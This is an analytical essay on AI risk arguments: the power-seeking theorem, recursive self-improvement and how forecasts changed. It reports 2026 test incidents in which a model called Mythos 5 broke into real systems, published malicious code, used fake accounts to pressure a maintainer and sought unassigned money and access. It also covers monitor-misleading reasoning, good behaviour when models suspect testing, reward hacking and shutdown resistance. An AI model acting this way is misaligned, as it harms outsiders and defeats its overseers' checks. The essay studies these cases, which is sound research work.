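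Suppose the bus system should value each punctual bus at 1 point and people's control over their own future at 10,000 points. If training gets both values wrong by 20%, the system still won't take over the world to make 100 more buses punctual. But if it adds up punctual buses without limit, and controlling the world would let it run a million more of them, those buses outweigh people's control over their future even though both values are correct. A critic of Thorstad could use this example to argue that a small mistake in the form of a goal may matter more than a large mistake in its weights. The example doesn't show whether training tends to produce unlimited goals.

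Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. One program, rewarded when it could see no dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys and ignore the chests that the keys opened. But he thinks such errors come mostly from very simple systems, and that language models understand human morality too well to make disastrous errors of this kind. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

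This is fair evidence that the model understands the instruction, but weaker evidence about what a model would do during a long task, because knowing that an act is wrong doesn't guarantee avoiding it.

### Dreamland and the trouble with counting

Thorstad makes three objections to the power-seeking theorem. The first is that the theorem proves the wrong thing, because a system that resists shutdown need not want to disempower humanity. It might resist in order to save the whales. Resistance would, however, make a system that already wanted to disempower humanity harder to stop.

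The second objection uses an example he calls Dreamland. In it, developers replace the shutdown state with a large network of states in which the system does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The system can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland has ten states in our small example and staying in the real world still leads only to A or B, then ten of the twelve outcomes are in Dreamland. Going there is therefore the best move under 83% of the possible rankings of the outcomes.

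Defenders of the theorem must then either accept that most systems would choose to count sheep forever, which would give developers an easy way to make them safe, or say that a clever system would see that all of Dreamland is much the same as being switched off. The second reply seems more plausible, but it means we can't predict what a system will prefer by counting states, as the original argument did.

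Thorstad's last objection is that we can't learn much about the values a trained system will have by counting the values it could have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of possible criminals without making him any more likely to be one.

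The 67% chance of staying on in the table is based on all six rankings being equally likely. If training made each of the two rankings that favour shutdown 45% likely, the chance that the system stays on would fall to 10%, even though the list of rankings would be the same.

Training could also make a system resist shutdown more often than a random one would, because developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and an agent that has been switched off can't finish anything. Thorstad's objection removes counting as a reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that trained systems are safe. To find out whether they are, we have to look at the systems training has produced.

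### Four incidents at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, far longer than anything in the 2025 experiments on goal-directedness.

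In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository and used information from one of the systems that installed the package to get into a real company's database. The incident is good evidence that systems can plan towards an objective for hours. It also supports the claim that objectives can be partly wrong, since the model put solving an exercise ahead of the interests of strangers. The model also tried to get accounts and money that it needed but had not been given, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale.

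The model didn't seek more than the exercise seemed to require. Anthropic found two faults, which it called recklessness and biased reasoning. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence. Some of the models tried to stop the task. A search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The finding about concealment needs some qualification. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they weren't. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the rest of the task, those copies were much more likely to recognise it as real. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions when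 it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. The reasoning misled the monitor, whether or not the model intended it to.

The assessment also supports Thorstad's view that training matters more than the number of possible goals. Anthropic tested nine models on a simplified version of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. The eight ordinary models never attacked, while the ninth, which researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks, attacked in 38% of runs.

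Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure, while the other skipped those tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake that probably made the model less aligned. This is a mild real example of what Carlsmith's third premise describes, since the less safe system was more attractive to release. But the safer version wasn't much harder to build, and Anthropic now doubts that the practice tasks made it less pleasant to use.

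### The UK replay

Mythos 5 was also involved in a separate incident in July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards. UK AISI said this combination does not reflect how the public uses these models.

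In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the case in a simulation. During a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four of these added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

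An explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than evidence of harm, though it did not always work. The gap between the model's statements and its actions also weakens the evidence from Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o. Five other models showed a similar gap. None of this shows that Mythos 5 sought power for its own sake. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had given it too strong a tendency to complete tasks, but they call their evidence for this indirect.

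They also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
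| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, which suggests that developers can correct this kind of behaviour. But the newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, and they may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-5.5's result of zero is also hard to interpret, because the model mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped short of an attack. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further.

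Some of the figures may be too high. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might be more careful with real people. Anthropic had a similar problem in its simulations, where its models took severely harmful actions only after stating that something about the situation was fake.

Other tests by UK AISI had mixed results. In one set of cybersecurity tests, the institute found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models didn't cheat more. It attributes the differences between models largely to training. These results support the claim that objectives are often partly wrong, but count against the idea that greater capability makes them worse. In another set, the institute gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 opportunities to sabotage safety research, and neither did so spontaneously. This is evidence against the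 claim that systems would seek power, at least in those scenarios, although the institute couldn't rule out that the models recognised they were being tested.

### What would count against the premise

The claim that systems plan towards objectives would be weaker if companies automated long projects with tools that had no lasting objectives, but the length of the 2026 incidents is evidence for the claim. The claim that power would help systems reach their objectives would be harder to refute, though it would matter less if agents with narrow permissions could do nearly all useful work as well as agents with broad ones.

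If models' rate of harmful conduct stayed close to zero on long and even impossible tasks, in tests they couldn't distinguish from real work, that would be evidence against partly wrong objectives. Evidence against power-seeking itself would require systems to find unguarded access that would help them and not use it, even if nobody had forbidden it. Mythos 5 repeatedly failed this kind of test, but the results for Opus 5.5 are encouraging if they don't depend on the model recognising the test.

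Very little of the evidence so far bears directly on whether AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. If systems that took extra access for a task consistently gave it up afterward, that would count against the claim that they would seek such power. A system that kept the access, or gathered resources that served no assigned task, would be evidence for it.

A test that finds no ambitions far beyond a model's tasks is less reassuring if the model would probably hide them. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that a model has such ambitions. A clean test lowers that chance to only about 18% if such a model would hide them from testers 90% of the time, and to about 11% if it would hide them half the time. Mythos 5 acted openly and reasoned badly about its surroundings, which suggests that models like it would often reveal such ambitions. Anthropic expects that more capable models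 may recognise tests and behave better during them, which would make a clean result weaker evidence.

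## Will AI speed up its own improvement?

People need time to find out whether an AI system is hiding its ambitions, and more time to correct it if it is. How much time they will have depends partly on whether AI speeds up its own development.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work "could design even better machines". He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The computer scientist Conitzer (2026) notes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the idea stayed theoretical for over half a century, until AI companies began to pursue it.

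In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers argued from three premises: people will build AI as intelligent as they are, this AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that will lead to AI far more intelligent than us, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. The last premise assumes that a more intelligent designer can make a correspondingly more intelligent successor. If every system can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the 25th successor will be about 11 times as intelligent as the original. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no successor will be more than 22% more intelligent than the original.

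For today's AI to produce runaway progress, which keeps getting faster without any increase in human effort, four claims must be true: AI can do AI research, the research yields better AI, the gains don't shrink too fast as the easy discoveries run out, and nothing else becomes a bottleneck. Progress can become faster if only the first two are true. A reader who gives the claims 90%, 90%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the ones before, should put faster progress at 81% and runaway progress at 16%. Conitzer's working group at a 2026 safety event found that it first had to settle which of the two it was discussing. Conitzer thinks "recursive self-improvement" has already begun, if the term includes a process in which people still do some of the steps.

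### A simple model of returns

Software efficiency is how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. When it doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AIs doing research. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Economists' models of research suggest that if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

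Suppose r is 2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 1.41 times as much new research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much new research as the last. Twice as many researchers need twice as long to do it. In general,

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

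The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 24 | 14.3 | 12 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| Third | 48 | 17.0 | 12 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 96 | 20.2 | 12 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 192 | 24.0 | 12 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| **All five** | **31 years** | **7.3 years** | **5 years** | **4.0 years** | **2.8 years** |

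If r stayed at 2, efficiency would become infinite after about 41 months. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall, and the practical question is how much software improves before then.

Values of r just above and just below 1 lead to very different outcomes in the long run, but the outcomes don't differ much at first. Efficiency rises 32-fold in about four years if r is 1.2 and in about seven if it is 0.8. The starting pace can matter more than r. If automation suddenly multiplied the amount of research tenfold, efficiency would rise 32-fold in under nine months even with an r of 0.8, although progress would be slowing down the whole time.

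The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of their product. With a fixed stock of computers, twice as many AI researchers would then do only 1.41 times as much research, and runaway progress would need an r above 2. At an r of exactly 2, every doubling would take 12 months, and at an r of 1.2, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last.

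But better software can also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If it halves that amount, the same computers can run twice as many experiments, and the threshold falls back to 1. This applies to discoveries that can be made in small experiments, but not to ideas that can be tested only in the largest training run the company can afford.

### How much AI research can AI do?

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often the company's agents complete the work its researchers give them. In October, the agents finished without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they failed at 75% of tasks that involved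 code for running trained models.

If research consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks and checking the agents' work took no time, a 46% success rate would let people work up to 1.85 times as fast, because they would still have to do the other 54% of tasks themselves. Real research also includes deciding what to do next, and OpenAI's September report of the same name found that agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The September success rates also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If AI does worse on those, the rates are too high.

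People still contribute research taste, the judgment of which problems and experiments are worth the effort. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models do one part of this, designing experiments and learning from the results. It used eight new research tasks, such as choosing training data or protecting a model against hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment, and a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code. The budget was 40 hours on one advanced chip. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with experience at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the standard.

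Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, so if an expert needed 23 hours of computing to reach a score, the model would typically need 10. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differed widely between tasks. Models' efficiency by this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

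This is the most direct evidence available bearing on the explosion argument, since getting twice as much from each experiment in effect doubles the computing power for research. But the tasks were easy to score, and the researchers chose the problems. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. And while models reached the experts' scores sooner and sooner, the quality of their final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration.

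Jaffe and Sherburn also found that none of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

AI does worse at choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers human researchers went on to publish, and found that the AI agents fell well short. They could often identify the directions a field was pursuing but had more trouble turning them into concrete approaches. This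 benchmark uses human researchers' choices as the standard, so it would give no credit to a brilliant idea that nobody else had pursued.

### Is AI already making AI progress faster?

The best attempt to answer whether AI is speeding up its own improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

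The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, so outsiders have to take that attribution largely on trust.

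A doubling of the overall pace of progress would imply a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that better algorithms must provide all the extra progress, because training compute is growing no faster than before. These algorithms would have to arrive about two to three times as fast. If computing power and labour matter equally in finding them, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Several months at the new pace have also made further discoveries harder, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten.

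Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speedup, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly close. Such reports are weak support, though. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's staff surveys in May 2026, it criticised the sample size and wording and noted how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled what individual researchers could do.

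Anthropic's faster progress may instead come from reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach models to work through problems at length. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread that began in 2024, responds to METR's report by noting that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Reasoning training was the likely cause then, and Anthropic may have gained the same benefit a year later. The research group Epoch AI also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, on three of its four measures.

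METR's position is similar, since it thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic sped up because of a late benefit from reasoning training, it should be moving at a new, steady pace in 2027, but if AI is speeding up its own improvement, the pace should keep rising.

Data from OpenAI raise the same problem. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to these data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

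That would be striking evidence that research is yielding better AI faster, but it comes from 13 models, one company and one collection of code. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Loss also doesn't reflect later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Broader capability indexes don't show the sharp break either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

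### Do the gains shrink too fast?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not offered nearly enough evidence for it. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

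This shows that returns diminish, but the explosion argument fails only if they diminish steeply enough. While the number of chip researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, chip density doubled about 20 times. That gives an r of roughly 5, far above the threshold. Software may be quite different from chips, so the example doesn't show that the explosion argument is right, but it does show that we can't refute the argument just by pointing out that research is getting harder.

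Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, linear gains in areas such as chess. But whether gains look linear depends heavily on the scale. Chess ratings are built so that each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. The argument depends on how much more research a better system can do. Choosing a scale is hard even for that, since one of Jaffe and Sherburn's two measures doubles every three months and the other every 14.6 months.

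The value of r depends on how fast research input grew as well as how fast algorithms improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, estimates that algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year, or 2.6 doublings. This would make r 2.6 if research input doubled once a year over the same period, but only 1 if input doubled 2.6 times a year. Research input is hard to measure because it includes the number of researchers, their skill and the computing power for experiments.

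Direct estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually complete records. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled a software explosion using a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. If that range is right, any of the futures in the table above could happen.

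*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the threshold differently, by how much research productivity rises with each additional point on the ECI. In its model, acceleration sustains itself if a one-point improvement raises research productivity by more than 15%. The paper estimates 9% per point from an assumed fourfold gain over two years, which it describes as very likely too high. That is reassuring, but the margin is smaller than the percentages suggest. A fourfold gain at 9% per point corresponds to about 16 points, and a gain of slightly over ninefold across the same 16 points would have reached the threshold. Cotra's guess for the increase in labour productivity is tenfold, though her figure isn't directly comparable because it leaves out the computing power that research also needs.

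The result from *TasteVal*, by contrast, suggests that a sustained acceleration is more likely. The AI Futures Model, which some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* use, had given a 51% chance that improvements in research taste alone could sustain an acceleration. Using Jaffe and Sherburn's trend raises this to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that taste improves as quickly in research on thousands of chips as it did in tasks on one.

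### Will something else become the bottleneck?

Thorstad's other main objection is that a process can move no faster than its slowest essential part. If 40% of the time in a research project goes on experiments that nobody can shorten, infinitely fast researchers would finish it only 2.5 times as fast. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build. Similarly, but on a smaller scale, OpenAI expects that as agents take over more tasks, researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks agents do badly, and that computing power may matter more.

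METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats this as one of the two central conclusions of METR's report and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Progress could become considerably faster in a year without an obvious obstacle, but the finding doesn't rule out limits that appear only at ten or a hundred times today's pace.

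Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven the recent growth in capabilities more than additional computing power has. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. So software can improve a lot without ever-larger training runs, which makes an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of computers easier to imagine. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If companies found those algorithms by running huge numbers of experiments, AI systems doing research would compete for the same chips.

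How much this matters depends on how well one resource can replace the other. An AI with better taste needs fewer experiments, and *TasteVal* suggests this substitution is already possible on a small scale. Nobody outside the companies can yet check whether it works as well for the largest models.

Erdil gives bottlenecks a lot of weight. In 2025 he and Matthew Barnett argued that research needs data and experiments as well as reasoning, so automating the reasoning would achieve less than many people expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Patel had recently moved to much shorter timelines. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan had argued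 that human and organisational change would set the pace of AI's effects.

Erdil gives a 20% chance that an explosion will both happen and produce AI that surpasses every human expert within about two years, by the end of 2028. This isn't his probability that AI will ever speed up its own improvement. Erdil is among the forecasters who expect a longer wait, but he isn't a sceptic in the ordinary sense, because he still sees a one-in-five chance of an outcome that would leave governments very little time to prepare.

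### What happens to the time for correction

Suppose a government needs 34 months to respond to a frightening accident with a law it can enforce. If software efficiency doubles once a year, the systems the law governs will be about seven times as efficient as the ones that caused the accident. If r is 2 and AI does all the research, they will be 32 times as efficient, and efficiency will be doubling every few months.

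The same technology might also help people correct problems faster. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will work on alignment. If safety research sped up as much as everything else, people would have just as many safety results by the time AI reached a given level, despite having less time. The evidence on taste gives reason to doubt that it would, because safety proposals are hard to score and Fable 5 was little better than chance at judging them. Conitzer adds that if people hand over alignment research completely, building the system that takes over is the last alignment work they do, and any mistake in it stays. Faster research also won't speed up lawmaking or elections.

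Companies could choose to slow down. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it restricted work on its Astra models because of their hacking abilities. The following week, computing power assigned to Astra-class work fell by 59% in the training OpenAI analysed. About 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models, so restricting one system can leave most of the research running.

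Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on AI speeding up its own improvement, but such acceleration would change his probabilities. A reader who starts from his original credences and becomes convinced that progress will run away might raise the chance of a trillion dollars of damage from 65% to 75%, and the chance that it grows into permanent disempowerment from 40% to 55%. The overall risk would then rise from 5.1% to 8.2%. A reader convinced that AI will never speed up its own improvement might lower the same two credences to 55% and 30%. The overall risk would still be 3.3%, because badly aligned systems could also take control slowly.

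## How have published arguments changed when evidence arrived?

By 2026, people had evidence on several claims they could only guess about when they published their arguments. If one premise turns out to be true and nothing else changes, we can revise the estimate by replacing that premise's old credence with 100% and multiplying again. The table does this one premise at a time for Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, which originally multiplied to 5.1%.

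| Premise that becomes certain | Old credence | New total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 12.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| 5. Disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Confirming a premise divides the total probability by that premise's previous credence, so the total rises most when the premise was doubted. The clearest evidence so far is that capable AI agents exist and sell well. This supports the first two premises, which Carlsmith already thought likely. If both became certain and his other four numbers stayed the same, the total would rise only to 9.9%.

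Larger changes to the overall estimate require new judgments about the later premises. The same news may justify those judgments, but it can support either higher or lower probabilities. If APS systems arrive decades before 2070, there is reason to raise the probability of the third premise, because people will have had less time to make the systems safe, but also reason to lower it, because engineers will have real systems to study.

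In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't say there which premises had changed. Raising the first two to 100% would have brought the estimate only to 9.9%, so if he was still multiplying his credences in the same six premises, at least one of the last four must have gone up. If he had raised the first premise to 80% and the second to 90%, and left the last three unchanged, he would still have needed about 57% for the third, instead of 40%, to pass 10%. Readers can't tell whether he had become more worried about training, about deployment or about people's ability to respond, so they can't check his reasons against later events.

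### Learned goals and gradual progress

The best-known early version of the argument is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom discussed the danger that programmers would write a goal into an AI system and the system would take it literally. A system told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins.

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) pointed out another assumption in the book, that AI capabilities would jump sharply. In Adamczewski's summary, the argument relies on this assumption to claim that a single system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take over the world, and that people can't solve the alignment problem by trial and error. If capabilities grow gradually, rivals have time to catch up, and people can practise on weaker systems first.

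The premise about written goals changed because AI changed. Developers of language models still choose what to reward, but nobody writes down the goals such a model will act on. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce a system with its own objective, different from the one its developers rewarded, as in Carlsmith's maze with the green arrows.

Researchers could test the new premise. Also in 2019, Matthew Barnett suggested a game in which a program uses keys to open chests, and described how a program trained on it could learn to collect keys it didn't need. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later ran the experiment and got that result, though it was a small one from a simple program.

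The idea of a sudden jump lost support for a different reason, a general argument about how technology develops that didn't depend on a new discovery. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at a task, someone will usually have built one that is slightly worse. Adamczewski reports that Christiano and Grace dropped the jump but kept the concern about alignment, arguing that humans could lose control of the future to misaligned AI even if progress was gradual. Other writers proposed dangers unrelated to alignment.

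People who dropped the jump from their arguments could still expect fast progress. Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That is still far faster than today's growth of about 3% a year, at which doubling takes more than 20 years. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano now gives a one-in-three chance that, without a deliberate slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If that happened and output then doubled in a year, there would have been no four-year doubling first, and the 2018 forecast of a slow takeoff would have been wrong.

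### Did language models refute an older premise?

In October 2023, Barnett argued that GPT-4 had undermined part of the older case for AI risk. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), among others, had said it was very hard to state what people value in a usable form. But GPT-4 could judge, about as well as an ordinary person, whether people would find a proposed action acceptable. Developers could in principle use these judgments as the standard that nobody had managed to write down. Barnett stressed that he wasn't saying MIRI had predicted that AI would fail to understand human values, and he agreed that it might still be difficult to get a system to act on the standard.

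Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. He said a capable system would obviously learn to predict what people value, and that the difficulty had always been making it want those things. Bensinger had drawn this distinction in a 2013 essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. *Superintelligence* draws it too, saying that an AI might understand what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it.

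Yudkowsky is right that these authors expected AI to understand people. But Bostrom also wrote that it would be hard to define happiness in terms a programming language could use, and language models do seem to make that task easier. The older argument contained two difficulties, obtaining a standard and making a system follow it, and GPT-4 was evidence about the first.

How far someone should have changed their mind depends on how they had divided the difficulty between the two steps. A person who gave each step a 30% chance of success would have put the chance of solving both at 9%. If language models raise the first step's chance to 90%, the chance of solving both triples to 27%. For a person who gave the first step 30% and the second only 2%, the same news raises the chance of solving both from 0.6% to 1.8%, and they will sound just as pessimistic as before.

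Yudkowsky's unchanged pessimism is therefore consistent if he always thought nearly all the difficulty lay in the second step. Nobody had published separate credences for the two steps before GPT-4, so the dispute became about how to read old essays. Later evidence bears more directly on the second step. In the UK replay, Mythos 5 could describe an attack as harmful and still carry it out.

### A critic who became a funder

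Other revisions went from doubt to concern. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He argued that the institute's scenario was more specific and conjunctive than it looked. He also thought developers could build AI as a tool like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and shows it to you but doesn't drive you there.

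By 2016 Karnofsky was leading Open Philanthropy, and he announced that risks from advanced AI would be one of its main priorities. He now thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He had talked to many more people about the subject, and AI research had advanced quickly in the meantime.

Karnofsky's 10% resembles Carlsmith's first premise more than a conclusion about catastrophe. It isn't a reply to his own point about tools, and getting from it to a high probability of disaster would take several more steps. But even a modest chance may justify a grantmaker's spending on a problem that could be enormous and that few people are working on. Karnofsky's decision therefore changed by more than his published probabilities alone can explain, partly because his question in 2012 had been a different one, whether one organisation deserved donations.

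### The changing dates of *AI 2027*

Few authors have revised their forecasts as often or as publicly as those who wrote *AI 2027*. Their milestones include an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would give up all its human software engineers to keep, and a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could not have both. The table shows forecasts by two of the authors.

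| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, median somewhat later | Superhuman coder: median 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder: late 2029 | Automated coder: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid 2028 | Automated coder: mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

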